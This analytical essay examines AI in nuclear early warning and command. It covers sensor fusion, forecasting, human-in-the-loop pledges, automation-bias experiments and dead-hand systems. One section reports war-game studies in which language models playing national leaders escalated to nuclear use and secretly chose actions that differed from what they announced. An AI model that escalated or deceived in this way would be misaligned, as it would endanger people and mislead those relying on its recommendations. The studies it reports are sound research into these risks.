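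The low orbit makes this worse. Early-warning radars can detect an ordinary long-range warhead from 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres away, but one flying at an altitude of 120 kilometres only from perhaps 1,000 kilometres away. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, the radars confirm the attack at minute 15 and the warhead explodes at minute 20. If sending the order and launching the missiles took six minutes, Marsh's slower figure, the president would have to give the order by minute 14, a minute before the confirmation. According to Wright and Fetter, current American doctrine allows a launch on warning only after both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Better software would not shorten the wait for radar detection, and could make it more tempting to drop the radar requirement.

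The zero in the table may matter less than it appears, for two reasons. First, a fractional orbital weapon carries much less than an ordinary missile, so Wright and Fetter expect an attacker to use it against a handful of command centres and send slower missiles to the silos. The deadline would then affect the president's ability to give an order more than the missiles' survival. Second, they think the United States would still have time to respond in the cases they calculate, so an attacker could not count on preventing retaliation. They are more worried about a weapon that looks like a satellite until it starts to descend, which would give only a few minutes of warning. For either weapon, they point to pre-planned responses and moving the president in a crisis, neither of which depends on faster analysis.

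Existing weapons can also shorten warning time by ten minutes. Marsh has a submarine missile landing after 12 minutes, 18 minutes sooner than an ICBM, and software that saved three minutes would recover a sixth of that difference.

### One score from two sensors

Fusing data from several sensors can make warnings more reliable, because it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But to confirm a warning with two sensors, officers need to know what each one detected on its own, and a fused score can hide that.

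Suppose software starts from even odds that an attack is real and adjusts them as each sensor reports. If the satellite data multiply the odds by ten and the radar data multiply them by ten again, the odds become 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent. The odds also become 100 to 1 if the satellite data multiply them by 1,000 but the radars find no missiles by the time they should have, which divides the odds by ten. The screen would show 99 percent in both cases, but an officer applying the two-sensor rule would accept the warning only in the first.

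The calculation also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. If one program interprets both the infrared and the radar data, a flaw in it is a common-cause error, like the test simulation that reached NORAD's live display. Two separate programs could also share a flaw if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. Fusion can keep working after a sensor fails, which helps in tracking missiles but is a weakness in authorising a launch, because losing a sensor ought to make officers less certain.

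Designers can avoid much of this. DIU asks for transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where each piece of data came from. With that record, a display could show the satellite and radar assessments side by side and present a combined score only as advice. Richter and Tom have found few signs of such separate assessments in Chinese journals. They expect that operators short of time might rely on a high-confidence combined verdict even if the separate data were available, and better labels may not prevent this over-trust.

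### Learning from attacks that never happened

Machine learning works best with many examples of whatever the program has to recognise. Sensors regularly detect foreign missile tests, so engineers have plenty of launch data and can teach software to tell a missile from a gas fire. They have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack, or of the jamming, debris and deception that might come with one, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another.

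The usual substitute for real data is simulation, and DIU says it would favour companies that can generate or use synthetic data. Simulated attacks can test whether software copes with hundreds of tracks at once. But they contain only what their designers thought of, so a program trained on them may learn the kind of attack its own country expects, and a real attacker would have good reason to do something different.

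The same shortage limits testing. If a system makes no errors over a given period, we can be 95 percent confident only that it averages fewer than about three errors per period of that length. If engineers replayed fifty years of recorded warning data without a false alarm, they would show only that false alarms come less than about once in 17 years. To show a rate below once in 1,000 years, they would need about 3,000 years of recordings without a false alarm. The same limit applies to the present warning system, but engineers can trace how a rule-based check might fail, which is much harder with a program that learned its own patterns.

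Nobody appears to have published a test of AI on operational missile-warning data in 2025 or 2026. The closest published work may be on forest fires, which satellites detect by their infrared light, as they do missile launches. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) presents a program of less than a megabyte, small enough to run on a satellite. Its developers first trained it on infrared images without labels showing where the fires were, then refined it for fire detection. They scored it on data in which, as in reality, almost no pixels contained a fire, because a program can look very accurate on such data by finding nothing. They report that it performs competitively despite its size.

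That result supports the claim that software can pick out rare heat sources quickly. Older fire-detection programs use hand-written rules to remove false detections caused by reflected sunlight, which fooled Petrov's satellites in 1983. But many real fires burn every year, so researchers can check the software's results, and nobody disguises the fires. A missed fire may also still be burning in the satellite's next image. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether software would recognise the start of a nuclear war.

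### Chinese optimism and the American argument

Several Chinese analysts expect AI to reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. Richter and Tom cite a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun as one source for this view, which holds that AI in warning sensors can improve the data and help separate real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom suspect that part of the appeal is speed, because a strict two-sensor rule would slow a counterstrike.

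The technical papers support part of that hope. In 2021, three Chinese researchers proposed lowering the false alarm rate by combining several scans of the area where a target should appear next, instead of trusting a single scan. This is sensible and should filter out random noise, but it would not help against a fault that persists from one scan to the next, and it does not affect how long a leader has to decide. The analysts expect a cleaner signal to lead to calmer decisions, but neither Richter and Tom nor the Chinese articles they describe report a trial that tests this.

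American supporters make nearly the same argument. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, calls it "profoundly wrong" to say that AI has no place in nuclear command and control. He expects it to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning, as long as the decision to launch stays with the president. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) adds that AI might also reduce the chance of missing a real attack, which would make a surprise first strike less likely to succeed. McGuire's argument is based on his experience in government and the paper's on published reasoning about how much data AI can process, and neither includes results from a working warning system.

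The critics' evidence is indirect too. Agahi accepts that software may detect launches well but doubts that it can judge whether a launch is a threat, since that depends on the political and military context. This is a fair objection to software that judges whether a launch is an attack, but a weaker one to software that finds a broken sensor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that shrinking military decision times raise the risk of error and leave less time for a hotline call. Its warning is about military AI in general, and it does not measure how nuclear decision times have changed.

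Both sides expect cleaner data, so their more important disagreement is about what officers do with them. If AI filters the reports before two separate sensors confirm an attack, that confirmation could still catch a mistake by the software. If AI replaces the confirmation, as Richter and Tom fear in China, the same mistake could reach a leader as a confident warning.

### Who gets the saved minutes?

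If software shortens the assessment of an attack warning, the minutes saved could be used for more checks by officers, more deliberation by the president, or a faster launch. Strategic Air Command chose more checks after the June 1980 false alarm. A commander using the software could do the same, for example by telling officers to finish the automated analysis in one minute and use the next three to telephone the sensor sites.

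Other military projects have mostly used AI's speed to act sooner. Agahi notes that in the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster. DIU's five-second limit and the plans for Golden Dome require speed because an interceptor launched too late will miss. Nuclear retaliation from submarines has no such need for speed. But because both missions share data feeds, contractors and habits, a warning system built for interceptors may also rush the people advising a president.

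A rival's AI and weapons can also reduce the time leaders have. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI may make it easier to find warheads, missiles and submarines, so every nuclear power will have to assume a greater risk of losing its forces. A government that believed this would have a reason to launch sooner, however good its warning software was. Wright and Fetter expect something similar from faster weapons, which could lead countries to shorten their procedures in a crisis. American software might then give the president three more minutes while an adversary allowed itself less time.

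### Predicting a launch before it happens

Some developers want software that forecasts an attack before a missile is launched. In its invitation, DIU asks for tools that uncover "predictive threat behaviors" beyond what human analysts could find. Military planners call the period before a launch "left of launch" because it lies to the left on a timeline. The term appears in a 2014 memo by the Army and Navy chiefs on stopping missiles without shooting them down, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage and air strikes on launchers.

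A forecast of an attack would give leaders far more time than faster assessment, perhaps days. But it would rest on troop movements, communications and satellite photographs, which can have many explanations, while a rocket plume shows at least that something has been launched. Missile defence involves a similar trade-off between time and evidence. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) examines how soon a defender could fire an interceptor at a rising missile. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile moves less than 10 kilometres in height and distance, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 kilometres, and the defender has a much better idea of where to intercept it. Firing at 45 seconds could waste the interceptor on a harmless missile. A president who acted on a forecast would have no flight path to judge by, and a mistake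 would be far more serious than a wasted interceptor.

The available performance figures are not enough to judge how good the forecasts are. The New Republic reports that Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for AI in strategic decision-making, made about 32,000 predictions with one product in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78 percent, with about 19 wrong predictions a day. The totals do not show what the predictions were about or whether any concerned nuclear weapons. Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a rare event, because a program that forecast "no nuclear attack" every day from the start of 1945 would have been wrong only in August of that year.

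Suppose an adversary prepares an attack once in 20 years, and software issues one forecast a day and never misses. If the software raises a false warning on one day in a thousand, it will produce about seven false warnings for each real one over those roughly 7,300 days. Even at that accuracy, which is far above 78 percent, a president who acted on a warning would usually be wrong.

The data may be biased as well as sparse. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that the Soviet Union fed a computer system only selected information, most of which fitted its leaders' belief that the United States was aggressive, and this biased the system's results towards that belief. A modern program would process far more data, but analysts would still choose which behaviour counts as a sign of attack, and they would have no real attacks to check their choice against.

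Forecasts could still help if governments used them only for steps they could reverse. Governments might respond to an early warning by making a telephone call, moving the president to an aircraft or sending more submarines to sea. Rhombus officials told Politico that the software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that could have looked like nuclear preparation but was not. This is the company's own account, but the use it describes is sensible, because better information gave people a reason to wait.

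The danger is greatest if a forecast leads one side to strike the other's launchers, or if the other side expects such a strike. The other side's leaders would then worry about losing their missiles before any sensor had detected an attack, which would give them a reason to fire earlier.

An AI forecast of an attack could also weaken the two-sensor rule without anyone deciding to change it. Blair believed that NORAD let strategic intelligence stand in for one of the two sensors. If officers still allow this, they could count the forecast as intelligence, and a single faulty satellite report could then satisfy the rule.

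## Does a human in the loop prevent a mistaken launch?

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI in nuclear weapons systems by promising that a person will decide whether to use the weapons. This promise rules out a computer ordering a launch by itself, but it does much less to prevent the accident that critics of launch on warning fear, in which a leader gives a valid order because of a false report. A person can prevent that accident only by recognising in time that the report is false, and software could make this easier or harder.

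### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise, committing themselves to human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover the warning of an attack. Chris McGuire, who suggested a pledge on AI while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials thought the idea weird, and that it got into the posture review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". The drafters therefore probably did not argue for long about what "informing" should include.

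The American statement with China is narrower. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, but he counted it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

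Congress added its own version in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. Under that section, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, as the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes it. The section's title calls it a "Sense of Congress", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. It also uses the word "should", so it reads more like guidance than a ban. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the text, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

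In May 2026 the Trump administration reaffirmed in its national report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, according to an Arms Control Association fact sheet. It kept the word "informing" but dropped the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The change may only be tidier drafting, but it leaves more room for software to do most of the informing while a person passes on the result.

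Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, it had called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The fact sheet quotes both Russian texts in unofficial machine translations, so their exact meaning is uncertain.

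| Text | What people must control | Does it reach the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | In principle, without a definition |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Safeguards, message checks and the carrying out of the decision | Not directly |
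| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | Weapons systems, to prevent unauthorised actions | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the decision | In principle, without a definition |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Unclear |

### A promise kept, and a war by mistake

Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports a 99 percent chance of an attack. A commander shows the president three strike options, which another program has ranked, and says the silo missiles will be lost in seven minutes. The president chooses one. The warning is false, but a human has decided to use nuclear weapons, and the crews carry out the order with positive human actions. The launch would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement and with Section 1638. It would also pass China's test, because a launch ordered by the national leader is authorised.

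The 2022 wording might cover this case if "informing" required a person to examine the sensor data independently. But the Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to enforce the principle. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. It sets no standard for what the operator must know or how much time they must have.

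McGuire, who favours AI in early warning, would not consider this a flaw. The pledge does rule out a program error sending the launch order without anyone seeing it. But the deadline exists because missiles are on alert and the plan is to launch them before impact, and none of the pledges changes that.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

People sometimes overrule a warning system that reports near certainty. On 5 October 1960 a radar station in Greenland warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway, and the station corrected the report before NORAD told the president. The political scientist Nathan Orlando recounts the case in an article in the journal *Survival*, according to a summary by the Russian-language outlet RTVI.

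The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on it. The researchers asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person judged ten aircraft after five practice rounds. In most rounds, participants then received advice attributed to either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

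Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a modest amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Because the advice was sometimes right, changing an answer was not always a mistake, so these figures measure reliance on AI and only indirectly measure bias.

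A later study separates the two. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture, and only when the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer.

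| In rounds where the AI disagreed | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages count all the disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the matched public treated the two almost the same.

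Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers and took the survey three years after the public did. They also scored 77 percent on the practice task, while the public scored 52 percent, barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who can't tell the aircraft apart can be expected to take advice.

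The large number of rejections suggests that automation bias is not the only danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's computer correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A warning officer might dismiss a correct report that no missiles are coming in the same way.

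### Advice nobody has time to check

Horowitz and Kahn gave participants either ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft. People were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder, seven-second rounds. But the pictures in those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the shorter time limit. The limit applied to the first identification, before participants received advice. Horowitz and Kahn did not test whether time pressure increases reliance on machines because they consider that well established by earlier research.

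The design of the West Point study suggests one reason time would matter. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because participants could not check the advice when a key feature of the aircraft was missing. A president briefed before the radars have reported is in much the same position. The cadets' low error rate therefore applies to advice they could check, and a short deadline takes away the chance to check.

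Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators would trust warning software that had been right for twenty years, and they would have had little practice at catching its mistakes. The experiment did not test cases where people fail to act because a machine has raised no alert, as officers might if a program had wrongly filtered out a sign that a sensor was broken.

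Adding more people to the loop helps only if they judge independently. Suppose a warning officer and a president would each accept one false warning in six. If they judged independently, both would accept one false warning in 36. If both relied on the same score on a screen, the figure could be close to one in six. The officers who rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had minutes to check them against sensor data that did not come through the faulty computer.

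Training can probably help the officers, who handle warnings every day, but a president has had only a nuclear briefing and perhaps a few exercises. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs get users to verify a machine's output. They also report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A single confidence score is a very simple explanation, so it may have this effect.

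### Language models as national leaders

Much of the public alarm about nuclear AI comes from experiments with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play invented countries in a war game. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer studies have used different models and more detailed games.

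In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

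Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Payne warns that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of. Still, a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may not be cautious with one.

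The rules of the game explain part of the violence. Territory moved towards the side that acted more aggressively, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession usually lost ground. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that would escalate them further. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to support all his findings with confidence, and that new versions of the models may behave differently.

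Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend anything from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. They recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in more than 1.9 percent of answers.

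The gap between 1.9 percent and 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about sixteen turns. A player with an independent 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a quarter of such games, and at least one of two such players would do so in almost half. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring and from each side answering the other's escalation.

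### From player to adviser

In these games, the models played leaders instead of advising them, so neither study measured what a person would do with a model's recommendation. The West Point results suggest that people often ignore machine advice even when it is right. The games therefore provide little evidence about how often a president would launch.

Jensen and colleagues come closer to the adviser's role, since they ask for a recommended course of action. Their most useful result for a warning system may be how inconsistent the answers were. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options had changed. A commander who asked once would get one confident recommendation and would not know that asking again might have produced a different one. Staff could ask several times and compare the answers, but a short deadline discourages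 that.

Three of the eight models also became more likely to recommend nuclear options when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. A briefing during an apparent missile attack would contain both messages. Seven of the models chose nuclear options most often when the decision-maker was North Korea. Jensen and colleagues can't say whether that reflects sensible strategy or a stereotype in the training data, because their scenarios have no correct answers.

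A model could influence a president without recommending anything, because the set of options presented can raise support for a strike, as it did in Slovic's Iran experiment. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a set of tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Software that drafted options in such language could make a strike look like the moderate choice, even though a human would still make the decision.

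### Perimeter and the dead hand

Some strategists would take the leader out of retaliation altogether, or at least out of its last step. The main precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer who operated the system.

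The main dispute about Perimeter is how automatic it was. Its nickname, Dead Hand, suggests a machine that fires by itself, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because an officer would still have had to act. Moscow has not published the system's rules, so outsiders cannot settle what it would do today. If Schwartz and Horowitz are right, Perimeter had a human in the loop and would satisfy a promise that required only human control over the decision. But that human would have been a junior officer in a bunker, cut off from superiors, with little information except what the system supplied.

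In a 2019 *War on the Rocks* article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own to deter a nuclear attack on Washington. Orlando attributes such proposals to shrinking warning times, which he thinks faster weapons could reduce to three minutes. He writes that supporters see certainty as the chief advantage, since retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system had failed.

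The risk of a mistaken automated launch depends heavily on what triggers the system. Like Phillips's rule, a system that responds only to nuclear explosions and lost communications would prevent a launch on a false missile warning, but it would still depend on bomb alarms and communications links, both of which have failed before. A system that responded to missile warnings would launch on warning, even a false one, with no president who could refuse.

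### Would automation let leaders wait?

The best argument for automated retaliation is that it could remove a reason to launch early. Suppose a president thinks there is a 70 percent chance that anyone could still order retaliation after an attack on Washington. Waiting means a 30 percent risk that the attack goes unanswered. If an automatic system raised the chance of retaliation to 95 percent, that risk would fall to 5 percent, and the president could more easily wait to see whether any warheads landed.

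This addresses only the fear of losing the command system. A president who wants to save the silo missiles would face the same deadline, unless the machine could launch them after the first explosions and before the silos were hit. A delayed order of the kind Winnefeld proposes, or a better-protected command system, could also provide much of the same reassurance while leaving people able to call off the response.

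An automatic retaliation system could itself launch by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistaken launch is once in 200 years and that the system would halve it by making leaders more patient. It would then prevent one mistaken launch in 400 years, and would make the world safer only if it misfired less often than that. Engineers would need about 1,200 years of operation without an error to show this with 95 percent confidence. They could test the parts separately, but the most important failures affect several parts at once.

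Orlando replies that doubt and fear are useful. He argues that machines handle unfamiliar situations badly, and that human hesitation has kept false alarms from becoming wars. His evidence from Petrov's case is weaker than he suggests, because he assumes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have launched. But the Greenland radar, NORAD simulation and faulty chip incidents support the narrower point that people rejected false machine reports.

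He also concedes that states cannot verify a ban on automated launch decisions, and that an attacker who suspects that retaliation may be automatic has another reason to hold back. Suspicion alone creates this deterrent effect, so a government could have it without building an automated system.

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government might use automation to threaten others. They described a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia to British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. According to *Out of the Loop Again*, the public part of the experiment had 800 participants in September 2023, and about half read the automated version.

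Survey respondents accept the scenario as written, but a real government would have to convince its enemies that the launch was automatic and that nobody would switch the system off at the last moment. Its enemies could not inspect the software. Letting an officer stop the launch would weaken the threat somewhat, but if nobody could stop it, not even the leader who set up the system, a false signal could start a war.
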